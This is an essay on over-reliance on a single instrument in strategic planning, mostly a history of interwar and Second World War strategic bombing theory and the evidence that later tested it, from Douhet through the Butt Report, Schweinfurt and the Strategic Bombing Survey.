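# Over-reliance on a single intervention in strategic planning

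## What counts as over-reliance on a single intervention?

Over-reliance on a single intervention is a planning fault in which planners stake an outcome on one means of action, trust it more than the evidence warrants, and leave alternatives and fallbacks without resources. Writers on military strategy have discussed the fault most, because armed forces keep producing candidates for the decisive weapon. It can also arise in disease control, where planners might rely on an insecticide, or in the safety of artificial intelligence, where they might rely on one training technique.

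American counterterrorism policy in Afghanistan offers a plain example. In July 2021, President Biden confirmed the complete withdrawal of American troops and said the United States was developing an "over-the-horizon" capability against terrorism, meaning that it would watch for threats and strike at them from outside the country. The Washington Examiner's *Over the horizon, out of touch* (2021) argued that officials had fallen for the strikes' precision, low risk to their own side and dramatic video, and had talked themselves into believing that such strikes would suppress terrorist groups. This is a critic's version, and one sentence from a president can't settle how much of the policy rested on strikes. Still, the outline of over-reliance is easy to see, because the plan left no troops on the ground, offered one way of reaching the enemy and promised a result.

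An instrument, or intervention, is a distinct means of affecting an outcome, such as a bomber force, a blockade or a training technique. The objective is the end result the planner wants. In the Afghan case, the objective was safety from attack, not a number of commanders killed. A fallback is a course of action that planners have prepared and given people and money in case the instrument fails. In joint planning, several services or teams take parts of one objective under a common authority.

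A plan described as "joint" can still rely on a single intervention. Armed Forces Journal's *Conformity needs competition* (2006) looked back on the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which shifted power from the separate American services to joint commanders and a joint staff, and found people using "joint" to mean two opposite things, integration and unification. Integration combines the specialised abilities of different services. Unification subordinates some of those abilities to a dominant one and blends the rest in to support it. Only integration helps against over-reliance. If every service has signed a plan in which its job is to get the bombers to their targets, the plan is nominally joint but still depends on bombers.

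### Monism and pluralism

The usual terms, strategic monism and strategic pluralism, come from the political scientist Samuel Huntington's book *The Soldier and the State* (1957). In *A Balanced Force Structure To Achieve a Liberal World Order*, the defence scholar Owens (2006) summarises strategic monism as "a primary reliance on a single strategic concept, weapon, service, or region". Strategic pluralism is the opposite policy of keeping a wide variety of forces and weapons to meet a diversity of possible threats. Huntington argued that the American constitution's separation of powers pushes the country toward pluralism, because a service that the president neglects can usually find support in Congress.

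The argument for pluralism is that planners who buy only one instrument are in effect predicting that it can meet future threats. Monism therefore works only if they can foresee or control what the opponent will do. If the single vision is correct, things will be fine, as Armed Forces Journal put it, but if it is wrong, disaster follows. Opponents can also see what a force has bought, and the fewer options it has, the easier it is to develop a cheap counter. Relying on one instrument therefore gives opponents a reason to make the planners' prediction wrong.

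Narrow preparation paid off for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in its 2006 war with Israel because it knew whom it would fight. As Owens (2008) recounts in *America's "Long War(s)"*, Hezbollah did not have to organise for offensive operations, so it could concentrate on defence in depth and tailor its forces to the Israeli army, and it stood up to that army better than a weaker side normally would. But although it prepared for a narrow range of situations, it used a wide range of instruments, fielding long-range missiles, anti-ship missiles, anti-armour systems, armed drones and signals intelligence alongside its guerrilla fighters. Relying on one scenario is different from relying on one instrument, and Huntington's term is loose enough to cover both, which is one reason to want a tighter definition.

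The standard American case of monism in the strict sense is the New Look, the Eisenhower administration's defence policy in the 1950s. It centred on long-range strategic bombing, meaning air attack on an enemy's economy, cities or leadership rather than on its forces in the field. Armed Forces Journal argued that the policy left the United States largely without the means to respond to smaller conflicts. It also argued that a threat to use this kind of air power over anything less than a vital interest was hard to believe, because it could only be used in full or not at all. A strategy called Flexible Response replaced the New Look in the 1960s. However, the journal was arguing for strong, independent services, and there is also a case for monism. A monist policy usually costs less because it does not insure against everything. The bombers were mainly meant to deter a major attack, and none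 came, though nobody can say how much the bombers contributed to that.

Pluralism has costs too. Critics of the separate services complained that they bought duplicate capabilities, resisted change and clung to improved versions of old weapons. Armed Forces Journal replied that what looks like duplication in accounting terms may be useful redundancy in strategic terms. Its best evidence was amphibious warfare. The US Army carried out more and larger landings than the Marine Corps in the Second World War, although it had taken no interest in them before the war. Both services used doctrine and equipment that the Marines, whose whole purpose was assault from the sea, had already developed.

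It's a good example, but a selective one. The same competition between services in the 1920s and 1930s also produced strategic bombing, which the journal includes in its own list of innovations. Gray (2009), in *Understanding Airpower*, remarked that every community, including military ones, develops a protective ethos and a doctrine that defines it. Belief in a single instrument is likely to harden in a service that exists to promote it. A country can therefore buy many kinds of instruments and still have many people who each believe in only one.

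Pluralism also does not mean letting each service go its own way. Wills (2026), in *Samuel Huntington and the U.S. Navy*, notes that Huntington later criticised "servicism" and strongly supported Goldwater-Nichols. Wills thinks this undercut Huntington's 1954 advice that each service explain its strategic purpose to civilian leaders and the public. The two positions need not conflict where instruments are concerned, because a planner can want many instruments and also want one authority with the power to choose among them.

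### Three things that look like it

Concentrating effort at a decisive point is the most respectable of the look-alikes. Owens quotes Frederick the Great to the effect that whoever tries to defend too much defends nothing, and he uses the line to argue that strategy must set priorities. But concentration is a choice about where and when. A commander who throws infantry, artillery and aircraft at a single bridge has concentrated the effort and kept several instruments in play. (How far to concentrate, and when to spread, has a mathematics of its own.)

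Specialisation within a larger division of labour is not over-reliance either. It follows the economic principle of comparative advantage, in which each producer does the work for which it gives up the least elsewhere. Armed Forces Journal applied this principle to the services. The American Army prepares to fight and win land wars, while the Marine Corps prepares to project force from the sea. Neither relies too much on its own instrument, because someone else does the other job. Over-reliance is a fault in the whole plan, and it occurs when the people who divide resources among the specialists adopt one specialist's view.

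A planner who has only one option is not over-relying on it, because there are no alternatives to neglect. A besieged town with no relieving army and only one gate to break out by is in this position. Its commander may be too hopeful about the breakout, but that is a different fault. A claim to have had no choice should still be checked, because earlier decisions may have removed the alternatives. An American president who faced a small war in the late 1950s had few suitable forces for it, in large part because of the New Look.

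### Four tests

A plan is a clear case of over-reliance when all four of these hold:

1. The outcome hinges on one instrument. The planners expect it to achieve the objective and give everything else a supporting part, or none.
2. Their confidence in the instrument exceeds the evidence available to them.
3. Alternatives lose money, people or attention because of that confidence.
4. Nobody has prepared anything for the instrument's failure.

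The claim that an outcome hinges on an instrument is stronger than the claim that the instrument is necessary. Gray judged aircraft "quite literally essential" in counterinsurgency, the fight against guerrillas and rebels, but in the same passage judged that they could not lead the military effort there. A campaign would collapse without aircraft, but would not succeed with aircraft alone. Advocates often prove that an instrument is necessary and then claim that the outcome hinges on it. The tests for over-reliance do not rule out any instrument in advance, and neither did Gray. He wrote that airpower used independently has generally not delivered decisive victories but has proved able to decide which side wins, and he saw no reason in principle why it could never win a war unaided.

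Confidence is the hardest of the four to judge. It has to be compared with what planners knew, or could have found out, when they chose. Luck also affects how a campaign turns out, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the plan. Eisenhower's New Look plainly depended on one instrument, kept other capabilities short of resources, and left little ready for small wars. But that gap doesn't show whether his planners were overconfident or had knowingly accepted it to save money.

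Fallbacks are easier to check, but a plan with many instruments may still have no fallback. Gray insists that strategies and budgets are always negotiated outcomes. A defence budget may include a dozen instruments because a dozen interest groups each won something, even though no one asked which instruments could take over if the preferred one failed.

### From effort to outcome

Planners who trust one instrument tend to conflate effort, direct effect, the opponent's response, and the final outcome, though success at one step may not lead to success at the next. In a bombing campaign, the effort is the sorties that crews fly and the bombs they drop. The direct effect is the wrecked factory or the burnt street. The opponent's response is what the population and its government do next. They may give in, disperse the factories, or fight harder. The final outcome is the settlement, or the lack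 of one.

Gray drew this distinction between effort and outcome when he objected to the phrase "strategic airpower". He held that the consequences of military behaviour are strategic, not the forces themselves. Calling a bomber a strategic weapon treats a quality of the outcome as a quality of the effort.

The early air theorists made a bolder assumption about the middle of the chain, that a society's suffering would directly affect its rulers' decisions. In *Strategic Anarchy and the American Way of War*, Echevarria (2019) explains that for William "Billy" Mitchell, the American airman who campaigned for air power in the 1920s, and others like him, the central idea was that bombing would inflict intolerable pain on a population and so compel its government to concede. Echevarria notes that the assumption proved problematic in the Second World War. Bombers can fully achieve their direct effect,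 burning a city, and the government can still go on fighting.

The same gap can appear with other instruments. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda had a sanctuary in Afghanistan, where physical security let it grow and organise along military lines. The American-led campaign drove it out, and it broke up into smaller, less effective groups. Owens reported that by 2008 it had regrouped in Waziristan, across the border in Pakistan. The campaign had its direct effect and brought some of the benefit, but al-Qaeda's response then undid a good part of that benefit.

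A little arithmetic shows why success at the direct effect can count for so little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack destroys its target with probability 0.8; that the opponent, once hit, responds as the planners hope with probability 0.5; and that this response leads to the objective with probability 0.6. The chance of reaching the objective by this route is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

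Perfect aim would raise the first figure to 1, but the product only to 0.30. Raising the chance of the hoped-for response from 0.5 to 0.7, with the aim unchanged, would bring the product to about 0.34. Engineers can work on aim, but the response depends on someone else, and planners usually know much less about it.

A strategist can try to change the opponent's response through punishment or denial. Punishment inflicts harm until the opponent prefers to give in, while denial removes the opponent's means of succeeding, so that further resistance is pointless. The same bomber force can attempt punishment by hitting cities or denial by hitting an army's supplies. Echevarria draws a related contrast between pain and control. He says that Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote on bargaining in war, assumed enough pain would compel an opponent, but that compulsion also requires enough control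 to deprive the opponent of other options.

Correlated failure is the tendency of several instruments to fail under the same conditions. For example, thick cloud that hides a target from bombers also hides it from the aircraft sent to photograph the damage. Sometimes one failure causes the next. Owens, drawing on the writer John Robb, notes that transport, water and fuel networks depend on electricity, while the electricity network depends on fuel and transport. Correlated failure matters most when planners choose fallbacks. A generator that runs on delivered fuel, for instance, is a poor fallback for a city where the power cut has stopped deliveries.

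## Why did airmen believe bombing alone could win a war?

Between 1918 and 1941, airmen in Italy, Britain and the United States made much the same argument for the bomber. They said that nothing could stop it and that its bombs would quickly break a modern country's cities or industries, so armies and navies no longer decided wars. Anyone who accepted these premises had to take the conclusion seriously, but the airmen had very little evidence for them.

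Four years of trench fighting had made people want an alternative. Tami Davis Biddle's history of British and American ideas about bombing, *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (2002), adds that neither country needed a large standing army to survive. Both had long relied on warships, and bombers looked like another machine they could use to fight a war with few losses of their own.

### Douhet's version

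Giulio Douhet's *The Command of the Air* (1921) states the argument in its purest form. Douhet, an Italian air theorist, began with infantry, where he claimed that every improvement in firearms favours the defender. Suppose one soldier sits in a trench behind barbed wire, and attackers need a minute to cross the open ground in front of him. If both sides have muskets that fire once a minute, two attackers are enough, because the defender can hit only one. If both sides have rifles that fire thirty rounds a minute, it takes thirty-one attackers. Douhet used this reasoning to explain the long stalemate of the First World War.

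Aircraft could fly over any fortified line, and Douhet wrote that nothing anyone did on the surface could interfere with them in flight. He concluded that even the strongest army Italy could put in the Alps and the strongest navy it could put to sea would not protect its cities from a determined enemy.

Douhet's case for a quick victory rested on the speed of destruction. He thought nations had survived the destruction of the World War because it came slowly enough for them to replace their losses. Half as much would have been enough to defeat them if it had come in three months, he argued, and a quarter if it had come in eight days, but he gave no calculation for either figure. He also expected aircraft to drop poison gas, and perhaps to spread disease, so the bombing of European cities with explosives and incendiaries did not fully test his theory. The rifle example also has a gap, because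 Douhet counted firepower in favour of the man in the trench but gave it little weight when it was aimed at a bomber.

### Could anyone stop the bomber?

The best-known claim that bombers could not be stopped came from a politician, Stanley Baldwin, who told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through" and that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing. American airmen made the same claim, but as a promise rather than a warning. Kenneth Walker taught at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers. *Air Force Strategic Bombing and Its Counterpoints* (Trimble, 2018) quotes him telling students that a well-flown attack would be "an offensive that cannot be stopped".

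The First World War had already provided some evidence against the belief that bombing alone could win a war. Holland (1992) writes in *Fighting with a Conscience* that German Zeppelin airships made only 54 attacks on England because British defences were so effective. An airman could fairly answer that the record of slow, hydrogen-filled airships was little evidence of what a modern bomber could do.

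Biddle shows that the British and American air forces did a poor job of testing bombers against defences between the wars. They ran exercises and field trials under rules that skewed the results toward what they already believed about bombers. They also watched the air battles of the Spanish Civil War but largely discounted whatever did not fit, on the grounds that Spain was not a "first-class" war between major states. Meanwhile, the Royal Air Force (RAF) was telling the country that nobody could stop bombers while building fighter defences to stop German ones. By 1939 those defences were in much better shape than its bomber force, although the RAF had said far less about them in public.

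### Breaking morale

Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the RAF, expected bombing to work mainly by weakening people's will to carry on, an effect he thought would far exceed the physical damage. His theory relied on punishing the population rather than denying the enemy the means to fight. In 1918 he commanded the force that Britain set up to bomb Germany, and *Development of Air Doctrine 1917–41* (Cate, 1947) calls his design for that campaign the first articulate programme of strategic bombing.

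Historians disagree about how central attacking morale remained to British policy. In the usual account, the RAF planned to hit precise industrial targets and turned to whole cities in 1940 and 1941 because precise bombing had failed. Thin (2008), in *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942*, argues instead that attacking cities to break morale was central to the policy from 1917, and that the air force used ambiguous language to hide this because it could not openly advocate bombing civilians. A hidden intention is hard to prove, and Thin admits that his archival survey was too brief to be conclusive.

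The evidence about morale came largely from London, and the Americans also drew on it. In December 1917 General Benjamin Foulois, who led the American Air Service in France, observed two small German raids on the city, in which about forty bombs fell. Holland reports that he saw hundreds of people sleeping in underground stations, learned that factories stopped work, and thought the effect was out of proportion to the damage. That same month Foulois approved a bombing plan by Lieutenant Colonel Edgar Gorrell, who argued that the Germans must be vulnerable to terror because they had tried to inflict it on others. This inference was poor, because people who use terror are not necessarily vulnerable to it themselves. There were also signs that repeated raids had made the danger more tolerable to the English. Most airmen still came out of the war convinced that bombing could break civilian morale,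 although the fighting had ended before anyone could test the idea on a large scale.

### The casualty forecast

British officials tried to estimate how many casualties bombing would cause. Richard Titmuss described their estimates in his volume of the official history of the Second World War, beginning with the chapter *The Expected Attack*. During the whole of the First World War, the Germans dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, or sixteen per ton, of whom 1,413 died. The rate was much higher in crowded London, where the sixteen night raids by aeroplanes in 1917 and 1918 caused 52 casualties per ton and the two day raids caused 121. In 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's headquarters staff, settled on fifty casualties per ton for densely populated areas and assumed that a third of them would die.

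Eighteen raids are a small sample, so one bad day could weigh heavily. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), on a British government history site, records that twenty Gotha bombers killed 162 people in London and injured 432 on 13 June 1917. These were about an eighth of all casualties from German air raids on Britain during the war. The Air Staff, however, chose a figure close to the lower, night-time rate.

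The figure of fifty then stayed fixed while the expected tonnage grew. Lord Balfour spoke in 1922 of 75 tons a day falling on London. The Air Staff's estimate of the daily weight of an attack was 150 tons in 1934 and 644 tons in 1937. By then, as Titmuss notes in the next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the fifty had come from. They went on multiplying by it. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, considered an attack lasting sixty days and arrived at 600,000 dead and 1,200,000 injured. The total fits a daily weight of about 600 tons:

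600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1,800,000 casualties, of whom one third, or 600,000, die.

Officials responsible for air raid precautions later raised the multiplier to 72, based on reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938. In a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss set out what actually happened. The forecast column below uses the multiplier of 50, and its tonnage is calculated back from the forecast of deaths.

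| | Forecast of 1937 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 | 15 to 20 (1940–41) |
| Deaths per ton in large cities | about 17 | 4 to 5 (1940–41) |
| Tons dropped on Britain | about 36,000 in 60 days | about 57,000 by December 1941 |
| Civilian deaths | 600,000 in 60 days | about 60,000 in the whole war |

British planners overestimated how quickly Germany would drop bombs, but Titmuss traced their error chiefly to the number of people they expected each ton to kill, and the figures support him. German aircraft dropped less on London in the entire war than the Air Ministry had thought possible in the first fortnight. By the end of 1941, though, they had dropped more on the country than the sixty-day forecast assumed, and deaths for the whole war were still only a tenth of the forecast. The planners had in effect assumed that every ton would land on crowded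 streets. Even in a large city, a ton killed only about a quarter as many people as they expected. Across the whole country it killed fewer than one person on average, largely, it seems, because so many bombs fell where few people lived.

Some of the gap between predicted and actual casualties reflects good preparation, since shelters and evacuation saved lives. The German switch to night raids explains little of it, because the estimate of fifty casualties per ton was itself based on night raids. Titmuss also blamed uncritical use of the old data and a lack of research into high explosive, which the government had been unwilling to fund. The First World War figure for the whole country, sixteen casualties per ton, was about right for the large cities in 1940 and 1941. That was partly luck, but officials did have this lower figure.

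The forecasters also underestimated how many people bombing would leave homeless. For every civilian the bombs killed, they drove about thirty-five from their homes, temporarily or permanently, and the scale of homelessness surprised the authorities. The forecasters had expected deaths and had given too little thought to survivors who would need somewhere to sleep.

The fears about morale also proved wrong. In 1938 a committee of London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the official estimates meant three to four million cases in six months. When the raids came, psychiatrists' consulting rooms were deserted and officials had to coax people into leaving the cities, as The Spectator (1950) noted in its review of Titmuss's book. Titmuss went through thousands of government papers and found almost no sign that the fear of collapse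 rested on more than instinctive opinion. The main observation behind it was that Londoners had crowded into the tube stations in 1917 and 1918, as many as 300,000 of them on one night. He questioned whether this showed panic, since the authorities had barely thought about shelters at the time.

Officials arguably had a duty to plan for the worst, but doing so also did harm. Biddle quotes Winston Churchill complaining in 1941 that Britain had provided 750,000 beds for air raid casualties and never needed more than 6,000. Churchill thought the exaggerated picture of bombing had also played a part in the decision to abandon Czechoslovakia in 1938. Years of bold claims about bombers had ended up deterring Britain itself. The British had also assumed that Germany built its air force mainly for independent long-range bombing, as British theory recommended, but the Germans had built it mainly to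 work with their army.

### The industrial web

In the United States, lecturers at the Air Corps Tactical School taught from 1931 that a modern economy is an "industrial web", a set of industries so dependent on one another that the loss of a few can halt the rest. Cate stresses that their real target was industry rather than national morale, though they hoped that a wrecked economy would also weaken the will to fight. Their theory was mostly one of denial, in which bombing would stop a country from fighting by destroying its ability to make weapons. Holland points out that the theory also suited American scruples because it offered a way to defeat a nation without aiming at its civilians.

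Suppose ten thousand factories all need a part that only twenty plants make. The theory's appeal is that an attacker could stop all ten thousand factories by destroying those twenty plants. But if the factories hold six months' stock of the part and the owners can repair the plants in three, production need not stop at all, and the attacker has to keep bombing the plants. The theory works only if stocks are small, substitutes are scarce, repairs are slow and the attacker knows which plants matter.

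The lecturers saw part of this problem. They taught that random strikes would not disrupt an economy and that peacetime staffs should study possible enemies to find their weak points. They also expected the United States to fight alongside allies who could supply airfields within range. Yet shortly before the war, the study of targets fell to what Cate calls a "tiny" economic branch of the air staff's intelligence section. Biddle finds that airmen on both sides of the Atlantic made large claims for bombers but paid little attention to exactly how they would operate in war or how the damage would lead a government to give in.

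She traces this to assumptions older than the bomber. Before 1914, politicians and soldiers already worried that crowded, complicated industrial societies were fragile and that city dwellers might prove unreliable in war. Airmen read the scanty record of 1914 to 1918 in the light of those worries, without much rigour, and found them confirmed. Both air services also had an interest in this reading. The RAF had to justify its existence as a separate service, and the American airmen wanted to become one. (Biddle does not think this was mostly dishonesty. Strong interests, she argues, more often colour people's judgement in ways they don't notice.)

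William Mitchell, who had taken several of his ideas from Trenchard, wrote in 1930 that the enemy's main army was a "false objective" and that air power could disregard armies if it struck quickly at a country's vital centres. At the Tactical School, the faction that Trimble and others call the "Bomber Mafia" treated fighters, ground attack and reconnaissance as secondary. Trimble writes that the officers it pushed aside included two from the school, Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics, and George Kenney, a specialist in observation and attack.

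### The plan of August 1941

These ideas became a war plan in August 1941, four months before the United States entered the war. A handful of officers in the Air War Plans Division, including Walker and other former Tactical School instructors, wrote the plan, known as AWPD-1, in a few days. It listed the aircraft and other resources the army air forces would need to defeat Germany and its allies. The officers proposed a long bomber offensive to destroy Germany's industrial structure, which would peak in the spring of 1944.

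The planners expected to need more than two years just to reach full effort, far longer than Douhet's eight days. They wrote only that bombing might defeat Germany by itself, a qualification Cate tells readers to note. The plan also provided for air support of a landing on the continent, so the planners had a fallback, and AWPD-1 is not a clear case of over-reliance by the tests given earlier. But it still gave bombers the first chance to win the war, based on an untested theory.

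### The airmen's reply

Defenders of the American airmen think critics have exaggerated this belief. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Bogus Charges Against Airpower* (2002) denies that the airmen thought they could win alone and argues that the Air Corps was not lopsided toward bombing. Under the army's 1940 field manual, ground commanders assigned the targets, and the first task of offensive aircraft was to "decisively defeat important elements of the enemy armed forces", ahead of attacking power plants, steel mills and oil refineries. The Air Corps had 26 B-17 heavy bombers when war broke out in Europe in September 1939. Of the 20,914 aircraft it bought over the next two years, 374 (1.8 percent) were strategic bombers. At the Tactical School in 1935, lessons on "Air Force" and "Bombardment" took up 89 of 494 class periods.

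The United States did not concentrate its pre-war spending on heavy bombers, and its official doctrine did not hold that bombing alone could win a war.

The reply is much weaker evidence of what airmen believed. Ground officers on the General Staff controlled the manuals, and Cate says that air officers often paid them lip service. In 1928, for instance, the Chief of the Air Corps rejected a paper from the Tactical School because it subordinated the air force to the ground force. Airmen's statements to outsiders are not much better evidence. In June 1940 an Air Corps general wanted help from Henry Ford, who was a pacifist, and suggested persuading him that the bomber was not an offensive weapon.

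The aircraft figures show what the country bought, which may not be what the bomber advocates wanted. Counting airframes also gives a light observation plane the same weight as a four-engined bomber. Over the whole war, heavy bombers made up 15 percent of the army's aircraft but 20 percent of the money spent on them, according to the Air & Space Forces Association. The association also says that half the curriculum in the mid-1930s had nothing to do with air matters, so the 89 classroom periods were over a third of the teaching that did. None of these figures covers Britain or Douhet.

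The dispute over the word "alone" is narrower than it looks. The association grants that some airmen thought strategic bombing, if given higher priority and combined with the land and sea campaigns, could force Germany and Japan to surrender before an invasion. These airmen saw a use for the other services, but they expected the bombers to settle the outcome while the Soviet army and American submarines wore the enemy down. That expectation is enough to meet the first of the four tests for over-reliance.

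## What happened when the evidence showed bombing's limits?

Before the war, airmen could fairly say that nobody had tried their theory on a large scale. That changed in May 1940, when Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, began its offensive against Germany. Much of the early evidence about the results was disappointing.

The first bad news had come even earlier, on 14 December 1939, when twelve Wellington bombers flew toward the German coast in daylight. Five failed to return and a sixth crashed on landing. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the British official history, quotes a senior Bomber Command officer's report on the raid. He doubted that German fighters had shot down any of the bombers and credited "good formation flying" for the fighters' failure. Even so, experiences like this persuaded the RAF to bomb mainly at night, when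 fighters had trouble finding the bombers but the bombers also had trouble finding their targets.

### The Butt Report

In August 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had a civil servant named Butt investigate how much trouble night bombers had finding their targets. Butt examined 633 photographs the bombers had taken in June and July, and compared the locations they showed with where the navigators believed they had been. Among crews who claimed to have attacked their target, one in three had come within five miles of it. The figure was two in three over the French ports, but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district. On moonless nights it was one in fifteen.

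Even these figures overstated the force's accuracy, because they counted only aircraft that claimed to have attacked. About a third of the aircraft sent out made no such claim, so only about two in nine of the total got within five miles of the target. A circle of that radius covers some seventy-five square miles, much of it open country.

Bomber Command's leaders objected. Its commander, Sir Richard Peirse, said that such poor navigation could not have produced the damage "known to have been achieved", although that damage was itself in doubt. His senior staff officer blamed the weather and suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, whereas a later commander, Sir Arthur Harris, thought they gave them to the best. Butt pointed out that crews had taken nearly half the photographs at some moment other than the attack. But Peirse had little reason to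 be surprised, because in October 1940 he had estimated that only one in three of the aircraft he sent on shorter raids attacked the main target, and one in five on longer ones.

Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, suspected the figures were wrong but accepted that there was a problem. The RAF kept developing new radio and radar navigation aids, and brought three into service between March 1942 and January 1943. This was a good response because it addressed the fault Butt had found and because later photographs could show whether it had worked.

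The Air Staff also changed the target. If crews could not find a factory, they might still find a city, so the planners gave up on precise attack and took the German raid on Coventry in November 1940 as their measure. That raid had dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. An "index of activity" in the city fell by 63 percent and took thirty-five days to recover. The planners supposed that six such raids in six months would put a town beyond recovery, and they listed forty-three German towns with fifteen million people. Their sum for each month went like this:

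15,000,000 people ÷ 800 = 18,750 tons on the towns

18,750 tons ÷ 0.25 = 75,000 tons leaving England, if a quarter of the aircraft attack the target

75,000 tons ÷ 3 tons per aircraft = 25,000 flights, or the work of 4,000 bombers.

The planners now treated bad aim as a reason for a larger force. If *h* is the share of aircraft that attack the target, their method requires 1,000/*h* bombers, which is 4,000 when *h* is a quarter and 10,000 when it is a tenth. Under this method, only total failure could have led them to conclude that bombing would not work. The Air Staff had already been asking for 4,000 heavy bombers in June, before Butt wrote his report.

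Portal told Churchill in September that a force of this size could break Germany in six months. Churchill replied that the most he could expect was "a heavy and I trust a seriously increasing annoyance". Portal answered that Britain had planned its strategy and its factory production around the bomber since the fall of France, and that if Churchill no longer believed in it he would need a new strategy. He also wrote that informed people thought German morale was much more vulnerable than British morale. His argument depended on that assumption, because German raids had killed or seriously injured 93,000 British civilians in a year and Britain was still fighting.

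Portal had one very good argument, which was that in 1941 Britain had no other way to attack Germany directly. Depending on bombers was therefore not yet over-reliance. Churchill kept building them for that reason, but warned Portal against "placing unbounded confidence in this means of attack". In November, after a night on which 37 of 400 aircraft failed to return, the government told Bomber Command to save its strength for the spring. The Air Staff had once expected that bombers could win the war in 1941. According to Webster and Frankland, it now hoped they could do so in 1943.

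### Cherwell's sum and Tizard's

By early 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were both in the war, so the argument that "there is no other way" was much weaker. Members of Parliament were asking whether heavy bombers were still the best use of the country's resources. On 30 March Cherwell sent Churchill a short paper defending the bombers.

He reasoned from German raids on Hull, Birmingham and other British towns that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. Each new bomber would carry about 40 tons over its lifetime, in roughly fourteen flights. British factories would build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs fell on Germany's fifty-eight largest towns, that would be

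10,000 × 40 × 0.5 = 200,000 tons,

enough to turn most of the towns' 22 million people out of their homes. Hull had shown signs of strain after losing a tenth of its houses. Cherwell thought that Bomber Command could do ten times as much harm to each German town, and that this would break the people's spirit.

Sir Henry Tizard, another scientist who advised the government, checked Cherwell's figures. He expected 7,000 bombers, because factories usually fell short of their programmes. He also noted that if every bomber flew fourteen times and was then lost, Britain would end the period with no more bombers than it had at the start. These two corrections halved the tonnage. He then assumed that a quarter of the bombs would reach the towns, where Cherwell had assumed half, and arrived at 50,000 tons, a quarter of Cherwell's estimate. Webster and Frankland add that forty tons need not make forty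 times as many people homeless as one ton, because later bombs often fall on houses that earlier ones have already wrecked.

Cherwell conceded little. He said he had used round numbers partly to save Churchill the arithmetic, and that even on Tizard's figures the effect would be "catastrophic". Tizard didn't deny this, but argued that a catastrophe for the people of German towns might not decide the war, and that Britain might meanwhile "lose the war in other ways" by neglecting its defences, especially at sea.

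Tizard and Cherwell were arguing mainly about tonnage, which could be calculated. Neither had much evidence about what homeless Germans would do, or whether their government would care. Tizard even agreed that the policy might be decisive with the 4,000 bombers the Air Staff wanted. Webster and Frankland conclude that Cherwell's calculations seemed probable only to people who already believed in the policy.

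The government next asked a judge, Mr Justice Singleton, what bombing could achieve over the following eighteen months. In May he reported that bombing was not enough to win the war by itself but might prove decisive if Germany failed in Russia. The head of the navy quoted the report to support moving aircraft to the war at sea, and Portal replied that the report proved nothing.

Ten days later Harris sent a thousand bombers to Cologne and heavily damaged about a third of the city. In June he told Churchill that air power, properly used, could knock Germany out of the war "in a matter of months". But he had borrowed crews and aircraft from training units to mount the Cologne raid, and two more raids of the same size went largely astray.

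### Schweinfurt

The Americans still believed in precise attack by day. In 1943 they tried the industrial web theory on a target that suited it almost perfectly, the ball bearing factories around Schweinfurt. Nearly every machine needs ball bearings, and these factories made about half of Germany's supply. The best account of the results is in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), for which American investigators collected the industry's records and questioned its managers.

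On 17 August, 200 B-17 bombers attacked Schweinfurt and German defences shot down 36. On 14 October, 228 went back. The Germans shot down 62 and damaged another 138. No air force could go on losing a quarter of its bombers on each raid, and the Americans stopped flying deep into Germany without fighter escort. They did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

In September the town's output of bearings was 35 percent of what it had been before the first raid. But the Germans had large stocks, redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing, and spread production among more places. Machine tools also survived much better than the buildings around them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production. The planners had been right that Germany could not fight without bearings, and right about where the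 factories were, but they had underestimated how well the Germans could adapt.

American commanders responded by changing how they fought. From December 1943 they had the P-51, a fighter that could escort bombers deep into Germany. Portal had assured Churchill in 1941 that long-range fighters could never hold their own against short-range ones. The commanders also ordered the escorts to seek out German fighters instead of just staying near the bombers.

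In February 1944 the bombers attacked the German aircraft industry and hit every known aircraft plant within a few weeks, yet deliveries of new aircraft were higher in March than in January. The campaign still succeeded, though hardly in the way its planners intended. German fighters came up to defend the factories, and the air force lost experienced pilots faster than it could replace them. German generals said it had only eighty operational aircraft to oppose the Normandy landings on the day they began.

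### What the investigators found in Germany

The Survey's staff followed the Allied armies into Germany and inspected several hundred factories and towns. They found some of the records they were looking for hidden in coffins. They had no access to targets in Soviet-held territory.

German arms production tripled under Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942, even as the bombing grew heavier. The German air force accepted 15,596 aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944. Output might have risen faster without the bombing, so these figures don't prove that it had no effect, but they do show how much room the German economy had to absorb damage. Hitler had planned for a short war, and many factories still worked a single shift. British economists had assumed that Germany was already so stretched that any damage would reduce its war production.

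The results differed greatly from one target to another:

| Target | After the main attacks | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Schweinfurt ball bearings | 35% of the earlier output in September 1943 | Back to the earlier level by autumn 1944 |
| Aircraft | Higher in March 1944 than in January | Fighter deliveries peaked in September 1944 |
| Aviation fuel from synthetic plants | Down from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September | A small recovery, then far below the earlier level to the end |
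| Railway freight | Down from 900,000 wagons a week in August 1944 to 700,000 in late October | 214,000 in early March 1945 |

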